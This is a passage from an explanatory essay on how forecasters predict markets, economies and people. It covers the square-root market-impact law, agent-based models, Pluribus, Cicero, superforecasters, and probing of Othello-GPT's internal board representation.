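They repeated the test for 1,293 active traders, who presumably used very different strategies, and the average exponent was 0.493. This test is less precise because the estimates for individual traders varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.177, so real differences between a few traders could go unnoticed. The constant c varies from share to share, so a forecaster has to measure it for each one.

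Two well-known theories had predicted that the exponent would depend on how traders in a particular share split their orders or on the size of the orders. Sato and Kanazawa found no sign of either relationship.

The law appears even when researchers don't know who traded. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) built artificial large orders from public records, which don't identify traders, by assigning the trades to 20 imaginary traders. These orders followed the square-root law over a 10,000-fold range of sizes. When the researchers randomly swapped purchases and sales, the impact disappeared. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) also reconstructed large orders from anonymous data, using 178 days of trading in Apple shares. A square root fitted the data better than a straight line or a logarithm. However, the study covered only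 one company's shares, and Vasaikar fixed the exponent at 0.5 rather than estimating it.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) takes the law's universality as a hint that it results mechanically from how markets absorb orders, not from what traders learn from one another's purchases. The paper acknowledges that this is controversial, but whichever explanation is right, a forecaster can use the law to predict an order's average impact from its size, the volume and the volatility, though not which way the price will go next.

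It does limit how much money a correct forecast can make. Suppose a trader knows that a share is underpriced by a fraction e, and that the price follows the square-root law while she buys. Her profit on an order of size Q, measured in dollars, is

Q × (e − ⅔ cσ√(Q/V)),

because she pays on average two-thirds of the final rise. The profit is greatest when the final rise equals e, and it is then eQ/3. For a share with $1 billion of daily trading, a volatility of 2% and c = 0.84, an advantage of 0.1% justifies an order of about $3.5 million and earns about $1,200. An advantage twice as large earns eight times as much, but the trader still can't keep scaling up her order. This is a simpler explanation than Hotz's for why a good predictor of prices doesn't end up owning the market. Its own purchases use up the advantage, however well or badly it models the other participants.

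### Simulating an economy person by person

Economists have built forecasting models that represent individual participants. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates Austria with about 8.9 million people, along with firms in 62 industries, a government and a bank. The simulated firms hire, borrow, set prices and look for customers, and their combined output gives gross domestic product (GDP). The researchers set the model to match the economy in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. From each starting point, they ran 500 simulations of up to three years and averaged the results.

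They compared the simulation's forecasts with those of three much smaller models. The first, an AR(1) model, predicts the next value of a series from its current value. The second, a vector autoregression (VAR), does the same for several series together. The third was a DSGE model of the kind central banks use. The simulation's error for GDP three years ahead was 49% smaller than the VAR's, but the forecast periods overlapped so much that a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.50). Its error for GDP was between 1.7% smaller and 5.5% larger than the AR(1) model's, depending on how far ahead they forecast, and none of these differences was significant. The DSGE model forecast GDP about as well as the simulation did.

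Simulating millions of people and firms forecasts GDP about as well as one equation with one lag. Poledna and colleagues present this as a success, and it was one for agent-based models, since earlier ones could not compete at all. But it is little evidence that forecasting GDP requires modeling the participants. The simulated agents don't model one another either. They predict growth and inflation with their own AR(1) rules.

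More detail could still help with more detailed questions, such as forecasts for individual sectors, which Poledna and colleagues also made. Their simulation's error was 24% smaller than a VAR's for construction one quarter ahead, but almost four times as large for real estate three years ahead. The test may also have overstated the simulation's accuracy, because the simulation used final, revised data. In practice, Austria's tables of what industries buy from each other come out four to five years late.

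Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues extended this approach to 38 countries in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024). They added a housing market and more realistic households, and tuned seven influential parameters to past data, five for how much firms plan to produce and two for their prices. Their model was more accurate than an AR(1) model overall, and more accurate than Poledna's for every quantity they compared in 33 of the 38 countries. Each simulated agent stood for 1,000 real ones. Their model and Poledna's differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the improvement, but it clearly didn't require representing everyone individually.

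*The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) reports forecasts of Austrian GDP from an agent-based model that uses only one table of trade between industries and has no parameters to tune. Over nine years, the model's average error was 1.22 percentage points, compared with 0.91 for WIFO, an Austrian research institute. In years without a crisis, the model's error was slightly smaller, 0.42 against 0.48, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which years those will be.

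Simulation may be most useful for predicting crises. Standard models usually treat the economy as staying close to a steady state, which removes the feedback that can turn a fall in spending into a collapse. In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) built an agent-based model of the euro area to keep that feedback, and applied it to the Great Recession, the sovereign debt crisis and COVID-19. But three crises are a small sample, and a modeller who already knows what happened can easily build a model that would have predicted it.

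### What learned predictors find in share prices

The opposite approach is to use machine learning to find patterns in returns without simulating traders. In 2020 the economists Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu published a comparison of such methods. Their data covered almost 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016, with more than 900 predictors for each, and they tested the forecasts on the last 30 years of that period.

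The best neural network explained 0.40% of the variation in monthly returns out-of-sample, and a regression with only three predictors explained 0.16%. An ordinary regression with all the predictors did much worse than forecasting zero for every share, for the same reason that the agronomist's 20-parameter model lost. The network's 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06, three times the figure in Grinold's example. Gu and colleagues also tested a portfolio that bought the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and bet against the tenth with the worst. With shares weighted by company size, the portfolio's average yearly return was 1.35 times its standard deviation, before trading costs. The most useful predictors were recent price trends, how easily a share could be traded, and its volatility, all of which are macro variables.

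Trading costs matter a great deal for such strategies. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzger later found that the profits shrank considerably when they excluded shares that are hard to trade.

Kelly, with Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou, then made the bolder claim that return forecasts improve as models become more complex, even when a model has far more parameters than observations. They called this the "virtue of complexity". They took 15 possible predictors of the whole American stock market's monthly return and turned them into as many as 12,000 variables with random mathematical transformations. They fitted the model on as little as 12 months of data at a time, with a penalty that keeps the parameters small. A strategy that bought more of the market when the forecast was higher performed better as the number of parameters rose.

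In 2025 Stefan Nagel gave a less flattering explanation. With thousands of parameters and 12 observations, the model's forecast becomes a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂.

The model gives more weight to past months whose 15 variables resemble today's. Because these variables change slowly, the most similar months are usually the most recent, so the model bets that recent returns will continue. When the variables are volatile, all the weights shrink and the model bets less. Nagel argued that this simple strategy, momentum adjusted for volatility, happened to do well in the historical data. To check, he applied the method to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse, and it lost money because it still bet on momentum.

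Other critics that year included Daniel Buncic, who attributed the result partly to modeling choices, such as omitting a constant term. Kelly and Malamud have defended their findings. Nagel's experiment with reversals seems hard to rebut for the 12-month version, because a method that had learned from the data would have changed its bet. The experiment doesn't count against Gu and colleagues, who had decades of data on thousands of shares.

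### What happens when others find the pattern

In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how long such patterns last. They collected 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict share returns, and tracked portfolios based on them. Compared with the period each study covered, returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that had earned 1% a month would therefore earn 0.74% and then 0.42%.

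Readers of the published study can't have caused the first drop, so McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on how much of the original pattern was luck. They attribute the rest of the decline to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Portfolios based on published patterns also became more correlated with one another, which reduces the number of independent bets. But Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Grossman and Stiglitz would expect part of the pattern to survive if trading on it is costly, although the surviving part could also be a reward for risk.

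Capital Gains describes how trading on a pattern can remove it from the data. Suppose a careless sale of a large holding normally pushes a share down 1% in a day, after which it partly recovers. One trader learns to recognise such sales and buys when the price has fallen 0.5%, which stops the fall. A second trader notices the smaller dips and starts buying at 0.45%. An analyst who later studies the records finds that these sales barely move the price, and mistakes a pattern that traders are already using for noise.

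The newsletter concludes that to "fully solve" the market, a predictor must infer what prices would have looked like without a thousand other traders, replicate their strategies, and predict how they will react to losses. This is very close to Hotz's premise. It may well be true of fully solving the market, but a trader can make a profit without doing that. She needs only one pattern that is still profitable after costs, and she can test that by trading on it.

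Even a trader who considers the risk of being copied may need to estimate only the chance that someone will copy her, not who it will be. In another of the newsletter's examples, a trader can earn $1 million a year from a signal with a 50% yearly chance of being copied, or trade more discreetly for $500,000 a year with a 20% chance. If copying ends the profits, the signal lasts two years on average in the first case and five in the second, so the discreet strategy earns more on average, $2.5 million in total compared with $2 million.

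Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. The answers helped predict returns over the following days, especially for small companies. Returns from trading on these answers fell as more investors adopted language models, as one would expect if prices had begun to reflect the same reading of the news.

Competition between machines doesn't always remove a profit, though. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which several informed traders were reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. The programs observed prices and the asset's value, but they could not communicate or see one another's orders. In many of the simulations, they still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors should, so they all earned more.

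Dou and colleagues found two ways in which trading programs learned to hold back from aggressive trading. In some markets, a price that moved too far set off a period of aggressive trading, which made it unprofitable for any program to trade more aggressively than the others. In others, the programs learned badly, giving up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses. In both cases, prices reflected less of the traders' information. The programs were very simple and the markets artificial, so the results are weak evidence about real trading firms, but they show that programs can adapt to one another through the price alone, without a model of any rival.

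### Poker without profiles of the players

Game theory offers a way to play well against people without predicting them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks at random, giving each move an equal chance, breaks even on average against anyone. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, which makes it an equilibrium. However, random play doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. But a player who always plays paper is also predictable, and will lose to an opponent who switches to scissors.

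Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2019, took the equilibrium approach to six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. It learned by playing against copies of itself for eight days, gradually favouring actions that would have done better in earlier hands. During a game it searched a few moves ahead to improve on the strategy it had learned. In 10,000 hands, each against five professionals, it won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

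Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, many mistakes in poker lose money even when the opponent isn't trying to exploit them, so a sound strategy can win money. With more than two players, however, a player who follows an equilibrium isn't guaranteed to avoid losing, and no one has proved that Pluribus reached one. Brown and Sandholm based their case for the method on its wins.

Pluribus represents every player in the sense that it tracks how likely each of their possible hands is, given the bets so far. But it calculates these probabilities as though everyone used the same strategy, and it never learns an individual opponent's habits, such as bluffing too much. When it looks ahead, it also allows for opponents who lean towards folding, calling or raising, so that its play holds up against different styles.

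### Diplomacy and promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. An army that attacks alone can't dislodge a single defender, but it can with support from a neighbouring army. Suppose England and Russia have each promised to support a different French attack this turn, and France can make only one. If England is 90% likely to keep its word and Russia is 30% likely, France should choose the attack that England promised to support. France couldn't make this choice knowing only that players keep 60% of their promises on average.

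Equilibrium play doesn't solve this problem, because players who cooperate can settle into many different conventions, and a program that learns only from copies of itself may settle into one that people don't share. Researchers at Meta ran into this with earlier Diplomacy programs trained without human games.

Their program Cicero, published in 2022, learned from records of human games and conversations. Each turn, it predicted what every player would do from the position on the board and the messages it had exchanged with them. It assumed that people look for good moves but don't stray far from what humans usually do. In simplified form, a player in its planning maximises

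expected result − λ × (distance from typical human play),

where a larger λ makes the predicted moves more human and less calculating. Cicero then chose its own orders in response and wrote messages that fitted its plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, its average score was more than double that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

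Even Cicero used the same network to predict all its opponents, rather than a separate model of each person's mind. Because the league was anonymous, it couldn't use information about a player from earlier games. It needed each player's current position and messages, which made its predictions differ between players, but it could apply the same rules of behaviour to all of them.

### When a participant needs an individual model

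How much individual detail a forecaster needs also depends on the question. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) discusses forecasts of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other. Economic models with few parameters predict the average rate of cooperation almost as accurately as flexible machine learning does. That would be enough for a tournament organizer who wants to know how often people will cooperate, but a player deciding whether to trust her current partner would also need to know something about that partner.

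Most traders, like the organiser, deal with an anonymous crowd, and the price already combines what its members are doing. This changes if one participant is large enough to stand out, as the television presenter did in the market for a new product. Suppose a fund has to sell shares equal to 10% of a day's volume because its lenders want their money back. With the same volatility and constant as before, the square-root law predicts a fall of about 0.5%, a quarter of the share's normal daily movement. Anyone who knew about the sale beforehand would have a far better forecast than one with a correlation of 0.02. To make that forecast, a trader would have to study that particular fund, but mainly its holdings and debts. She wouldn't need to simulate its managers or the computers they use to choose investments.

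A trader who privately negotiates the sale of a large block of shares to one buyer is in a position more like Cicero's. She can see from the exchange price what the shares are worth to the market, but not how much more this buyer would pay, or whether he will use what he learns in the negotiation to sell before she does.

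## How human experts and superforecasters predict

A dealer who can guess what a buyer will do next has usually learned to do so by dealing with many other buyers, and often she can't explain how. Psychologists therefore study expertise indirectly, by testing what skilled people remember, questioning them about real decisions and comparing their forecasts with those of simple formulas.

### What chess masters remember

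In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players choose their moves. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. He also found that a master could rebuild an unfamiliar position almost perfectly after looking at it for about five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

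Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master's short-term memory is no larger than anyone else's. It holds about five items, but each is a "chunk", a familiar group of four or five pieces stored under a single label, so he can remember 20 or more pieces. This works because the same arrangements recur in real games. Remembering whole games hardly helped the master in a further test. He recognised four of nine positions from published games, and he recalled 83% of the pieces in those and 79% in the rest.

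Stronger chess players remember even random boards slightly better than weaker players do, contrary to Chase and Simon's earlier result. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, which had only three players. On average, a player rated 400 Elo points higher, enough to score about ten points out of eleven against the weaker player, recalls one more piece from a random board and five more from a real one. Gobet and Simon think that masters know so many chunks (familiar groups of pieces) that they find a few even in random positions, and a computer simulation of chunk learning produced the same pattern.

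Chunks are a compressed description of the state of the game, with no rule for how the state changes, so the recall experiments alone don't show how masters predict. But masters play nearly as well under severe time pressure, when they can't look far ahead, and the first move they think of is often their best. They therefore seem to find good moves by recognizing patterns, then check them by looking ahead if there is time.

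### Recognition first, simulation second

In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes finding something similar among firefighters. Experienced commanders told him they hardly ever compared options, and one said he couldn't remember ever having made a decision. Klein had expected them to weigh at least two options before acting.

Klein calls the fire commanders' method recognition-primed decision making. A commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, and so knows what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what usually works. He may imagine carrying out the usual response to check for problems, and if he finds none he goes ahead. He needs a longer mental simulation when the fire doesn't match any type he knows, or when the usual response looks likely to fail. Klein's team classed about 80% of the commanders' decisions as recognition-primed.

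In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but it didn't die down as expected. The room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed into a burning basement none of them had known about. He knew how kitchen fires respond to water, though he had no model of this particular fire. That knowledge covers a state and how it changes, so it counts as an implicit world model, even though he experienced it as a feeling that something was wrong.

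In 1988, the commander of an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf used a more deliberate simulation when two Iranian fighters circled closer and closer and locked their radar onto his ship or the one he was escorting. He tried to imagine a pilot who meant to attack, but couldn't see why such a pilot would fly in plain view with his radar on. A pilot who only wanted to harass the ships would do that. The commander held his fire and prepared his defences in case he was wrong, and the fighters eventually left. He modelled the other participants as just two types of pilot, each with one aim.

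Klein found that mental simulations seldom have more than three moving parts and six steps, which he attributes to the limits of working memory. Two Minds Theory (2020), a psychology blog, explains that experts can simulate somewhat more by treating several steps as one, much as chess players treat several pieces as a unit.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells Klein's most ambitious example, in which a professor forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy. The professor used three variables: inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He reasoned that the government would close unproductive industries, that job losses would begin after about six months, and that unemployment would rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%, which might be more than the government could survive. Less expert people named only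 inflation and unemployment, built no simulation and mostly followed their political leanings. The paper calls the professor's forecast relatively accurate. Unemployment passed 10% in late 1991, but it rose more slowly than he expected because the government was less ruthless and profitable firms kept their unprofitable departments open.

The professor's model is explicit and very small, and it doesn't represent individual Poles. Its main error came from the government, the only participant large enough to matter individually.

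Collins, reviewing Klein's book in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, finds the Polish case unconvincing. Many economists have made forecasts of this kind and been wrong, so one success proves little, and it's hard to see how anyone could practise predicting the end of socialism. Klein relies on interviews and observation and mostly compares experts with novices, so his evidence doesn't show whether the experts would beat a simple statistical rule. Interviews may also be a poor guide to how people think. Hegarty (2004) calls inventors' reports of mentally simulating machines anecdotal, but says experiments have since shown that people sometimes do reason about machines this way.

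### Formulas that beat experts

Other researchers have long made the comparison missing from Klein's work. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of two ways to predict how a person will turn out, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In the "clinical" method, an expert reads the person's file and forms a judgement, while in the "statistical" method, a fixed rule combines a few items from the file. The rule did at least as well in nearly every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. The experts did worse relative to the rules when they had interview data, so more detail about the individual didn't help them.

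Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that simple models often beat intuition in areas from graduate admissions to parole.

Meehl allowed for one kind of case in which an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he goes every week, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. This requires causal knowledge that records of his past Fridays don't contain. In practice, however, experts who can overrule a formula tend to do so too often, because they mistake too many ordinary cases for exceptions.

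In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that the formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. He used "improper linear models", which convert each cue to a common scale (its distance from the average, in standard deviations) and add the cues up. In one of his datasets, judges predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten items of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.57 for a regression tested on new data and 0.60 for equal weights.

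Equal weights work because most sensible ways of adding up the same cues give similar rankings. Suppose the ideal weights for three cues are 3, 2 and 1, and any two of the cues have a correlation of 0.3. The equally weighted score then has a correlation of about 0.97 with the ideal one. Its accuracy follows from

r(equal, outcome) = r(equal, ideal) × r(ideal, outcome).

If the ideally weighted score has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the equally weighted score still has a correlation of 0.48. A forecaster who estimates the weights from a small sample can easily lose more than that 0.02, for the same reason the agronomist's 20-parameter model failed. Equal weights still require someone to choose relevant cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought people are good at this but bad at adding the cues together.

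Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that forecasters often do better by ignoring information. With their "take-the-best" rule, a forecaster judges which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people, by checking one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable. The forecaster might first check whether either city is the national capital, then whether either has a top football team, stopping at the first cue that separates them. In 20 datasets from various fields, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues and was right 71% of the time on new cases. Regression used all the available cues, an average of 7.7, and was right 68% of the time, although it had fitted the original data better.

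In 2008 Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared a rule of thumb used by managers with a statistical model that estimates how often each customer buys and how likely each one is to leave. Under the rule, a customer who hasn't bought anything for nine months is considered permanently lost. The rule classified 83% of a clothing retailer's customers correctly, compared with 75% for the model. For an airline's customers, the figures were 77% and 74%. The two methods tied at an online music shop, where the rule's cut-off was six months.

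The main objection is that ordinary regression is a weak benchmark. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that take-the-best and equal weighting are extreme cases of a method that starts from a prior belief about the weights and adjusts it to fit the data. With an infinitely strong prior, the method becomes one of these rules, and with no prior it becomes ordinary regression. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did best. Giving doubtful information little weight therefore beats ignoring it, at least for a forecaster who can do the calculation. For a manager who can't, the nine-month rule may still be the best choice. Using simple rules also requires knowing which rule suits which problem, and that knowledge has to come from outside the rules.

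### When to trust intuition

In 2009 Klein, who had spent his career studying experts who performed well, published a paper with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his documenting errors of judgement. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The domain must have "high validity", meaning that cues people can identify have a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also have had enough opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

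Kahneman and Klein rated firefighting and medicine high in validity, meaning that the cues available to experts are reliably related to what happens next. They saw almost no validity in predicting the future value of individual shares or long-term political events. A domain can have high validity and still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but some plays are reliably better than others, and players can learn which.

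The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992, by listing professions in which researchers agreed that experts did their work well or badly. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants did well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers did badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, whereas an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never find out. Some of the fields where experts did badly, such as parole, are also ones in which formulas beat experts.

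Validity also depends on the forecaster's tools. Shanteau noted that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters reliable cues. Stockbrokers' cues become less reliable once they are well known, because other investors trade on them.

### Political experts and the tournament

Kahneman and Klein took their example of a hopeless domain from Philip Tetlock, who collected some 80,000 forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. At long range, the experts did no better than attentive newspaper readers, and simple extrapolation from past trends beat both. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field, while those who drew on many partial explanations did better.

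Kahneman and Klein blamed experts' poor forecasts on the environment they were trying to predict. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The example suggests that no summary of a population can predict a century of history, because a few people can change it so much. But modelling individuals wouldn't have helped a forecaster in 1880, who had no way of knowing who those people would be.

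The prospects for forecasting are better over months. In 2011 IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, began a four-year tournament between five research teams. Its questions had clear answers and deadlines, such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) say in *Superforecasting* that the tournament attracted more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions.

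Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won by a wide margin each year. Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe how the project randomly assigned forecasters to conditions to test the effects of training and teamwork. The training took about an hour and covered base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and common errors in reasoning. It lowered Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. After the first year, the project called its most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them into elite teams.

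In the first year, the superforecasters' Brier scores averaged about 0.125 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the project's other forecasters averaged 0.185. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.125 if she were about 85% sure of every answer, and 0.185 if she were about 75% sure. However, this comparison overstates the superforecasters' advantage in skill, because the project chose them for their first-year scores, which partly reflected luck.

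The second year is a fairer, out-of-sample test, because people who had merely been lucky should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the superforecasters didn't, two years in a row. Their average score in the second year was about 0.035. Much of the improvement over the first year could come from easier questions, since the questions changed every year. The superforecasters were also working in teams with one another by then, so Mellers and her co-authors describe them as "partly discovered and partly created".

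The project scored a forecast for every day that a question stayed open, so a forecaster could do well just by following the news and updating quickly. Comparing forecasts made a fixed number of days before the outcome is a better way to measure foresight. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. Other accounts of the project give 60 days instead of 100, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

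The claim that superforecasters also beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information is weaker than it sounds. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out in a 2022 review that the comparison was between the project's best combined forecasts and prices in the analysts' internal prediction market, so the method of combining forecasts may explain much of the gap.

Combining them was a large part of the project's success. Its algorithms gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average away from 50%. A simple version replaces an average probability p with

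pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

so that with a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This helps when forecasters know different things. If each of them is 70% sure for a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons would be surer than any of them. The best algorithms were on the right side of 50% for 86% of all daily forecasts. No member of the group needs a complete picture for this to work.

### How superforecasters reach a number

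Superforecasters start with a base rate and then adjust it for what is special about the case. One of the project's questions asked whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by the end of September 2011. Suppose that leaders as well established as he was lose office in about one year in ten. With three months to go, the base rate is then about 2.6%. Suppose also that he flies abroad for medical treatment, and that this is five times as likely if he is about to leave office as if he isn't. Bayes's rule gives

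new odds = old odds × 5,

which raises the probability to about 12%. The base rate is a compressed regularity, and the factor of five comes from a rough idea of how illness ends careers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) contrasts this with poor forecasters, who might give a 90% chance of war because North Korea seems crazy, or 10% because war is rare these days, and stop there.

When a question has no obvious base rate, superforecasters break it into parts. Bill Flack had to forecast whether either of two European teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader whom many people suspected Israel of poisoning. He first asked whether polonium would still be detectable in samples taken eight years after Arafat's death. Polonium-210 loses half its atoms every 138 days, so only about one atom in 2.4 million would remain. Flack read up on the testing and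 decided that this was enough to detect.

He then listed the ways in which the polonium could have got there. Israel might have poisoned Arafat, his Palestinian enemies might have done so, or someone might have contaminated the remains after his death to incriminate Israel. To see why the list matters, suppose these have probabilities of 30%, 10% and 10%, and that each team has a 70% chance of detecting any polonium. Someone who considered only Israel and only one team would say 21%. With all three routes, and two teams whose errors are independent, the answer is

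(0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.455.

The Swiss team later delayed its results to do more tests. Flack knew that polonium can also come from the natural decay of lead, and that ruling this out takes extra time. He took the delay as a sign that the team had found polonium, so he increased his forecast from 60% to 65%. In November 2013 the team reported raised levels of polonium, so the forecasting question resolved as yes, though scientists still disagreed about whether Arafat had been poisoned.

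Decomposing a question can inflate forecasts, because people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they imagine more ways for it to happen, even if nothing else has changed. In Tetlock's earlier study, some experts who worked through detailed scenarios gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Using a base rate helps limit this inflation.

Flack's forecast contains one precise model of dynamics, borrowed from physics, and a list of causes with probabilities he judged himself. It doesn't simulate the Israeli government or anyone else. Another superforecaster, asked in 2014 whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production, weighed its large reserves against its need for money to keep the public loyal, and noted that it might consider cuts futile. The forecaster concluded "Feels no-ish, 80%", which turned out to be right. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development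 of Artificial Superintelligence?* infers that forecasters like this one were not running a full simulation, because their notes don't include how the factors affect one another. It adds that superforecasters often divided only a few hours a day among many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people. But they distinguished carefully between, say, 3% and 4%, and their forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5%.

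Forecasters seem to combine patterns with small models, and the final step of putting everything together is mostly implicit. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* found that the best forecasters were better at detecting patterns and at inductive reasoning, but also knew more about world politics, were more open-minded and updated more often. These are correlations, so they don't show which of these qualities made their forecasts more accurate.

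Laboratory experiments can distinguish more cleanly between building a causal model and just learning which features go with which outcome. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these people do when they learn to predict a small physical scene. In three experiments, people's errors fitted the causal account better. They forgot or misremembered details that hadn't mattered to their goal, and they were unsure what would happen in new scenes where those details did matter. The scenes were far simpler than an election, and the study didn't show directly that leaving out the details helped anyone learn faster. But we would expect these errors from a compressed world model, because a person who has dropped a detail can't easily recover it when the question changes.

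## What neural networks learn when trained to predict

Psychologists have to infer people's internal models from their mistakes. Researchers can test more directly whether a neural network that predicts well contains a world model, because they can record and change any of the numbers it computes, called activations. Most of the networks in this work are small transformers, the design behind large language models, trained to predict the next item, or "token", in an artificial sequence. Researchers use artificial sequences because they know the true state and rules behind them.

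### Probing, editing and transfer

In probing, researchers train a second, much simpler program to read some feature of the state from a network's activations. If this probe works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that feature. But even an untrained network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so a fair test compares probe results from the trained network with those from an untrained one. Li and colleagues point out that finding the state in the activations shows little if it was already plain in the input. A network can also contain information it never uses.

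Causal editing tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations until the probe reports a different state, then check whether the output changes to match. If it does, the output depends on that representation, though it may also depend on other things. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a model inside ChatGPT that fully determines its output. In general-purpose systems, they expect at most a model that affects some aspects of the output for some kinds of input.

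In a transfer test, researchers briefly retrain ("fine-tune") the network on a new task whose answers depend on the same state. A network that already represents the state in a reusable form should need few examples to learn the task. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the network may represent the state in a form that the retraining didn't pick up. All these tests require researchers to decide beforehand which state to look for.

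### Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A square can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The model received only the names of squares, such as A4, without the rules or a picture of the board.

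In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02% when the researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games.

A probe could then read whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7% at the network's seventh layer, compared with 26% on an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes had errors above 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that this was because the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes work well when the board is described that way. A failed probe may therefore mean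 only that researchers chose the wrong description of the state.

Li and colleagues also changed the network's activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged about 2.7 errors without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in training. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

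Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. Without labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar features, so the representation of the board doesn't depend on one network's design.

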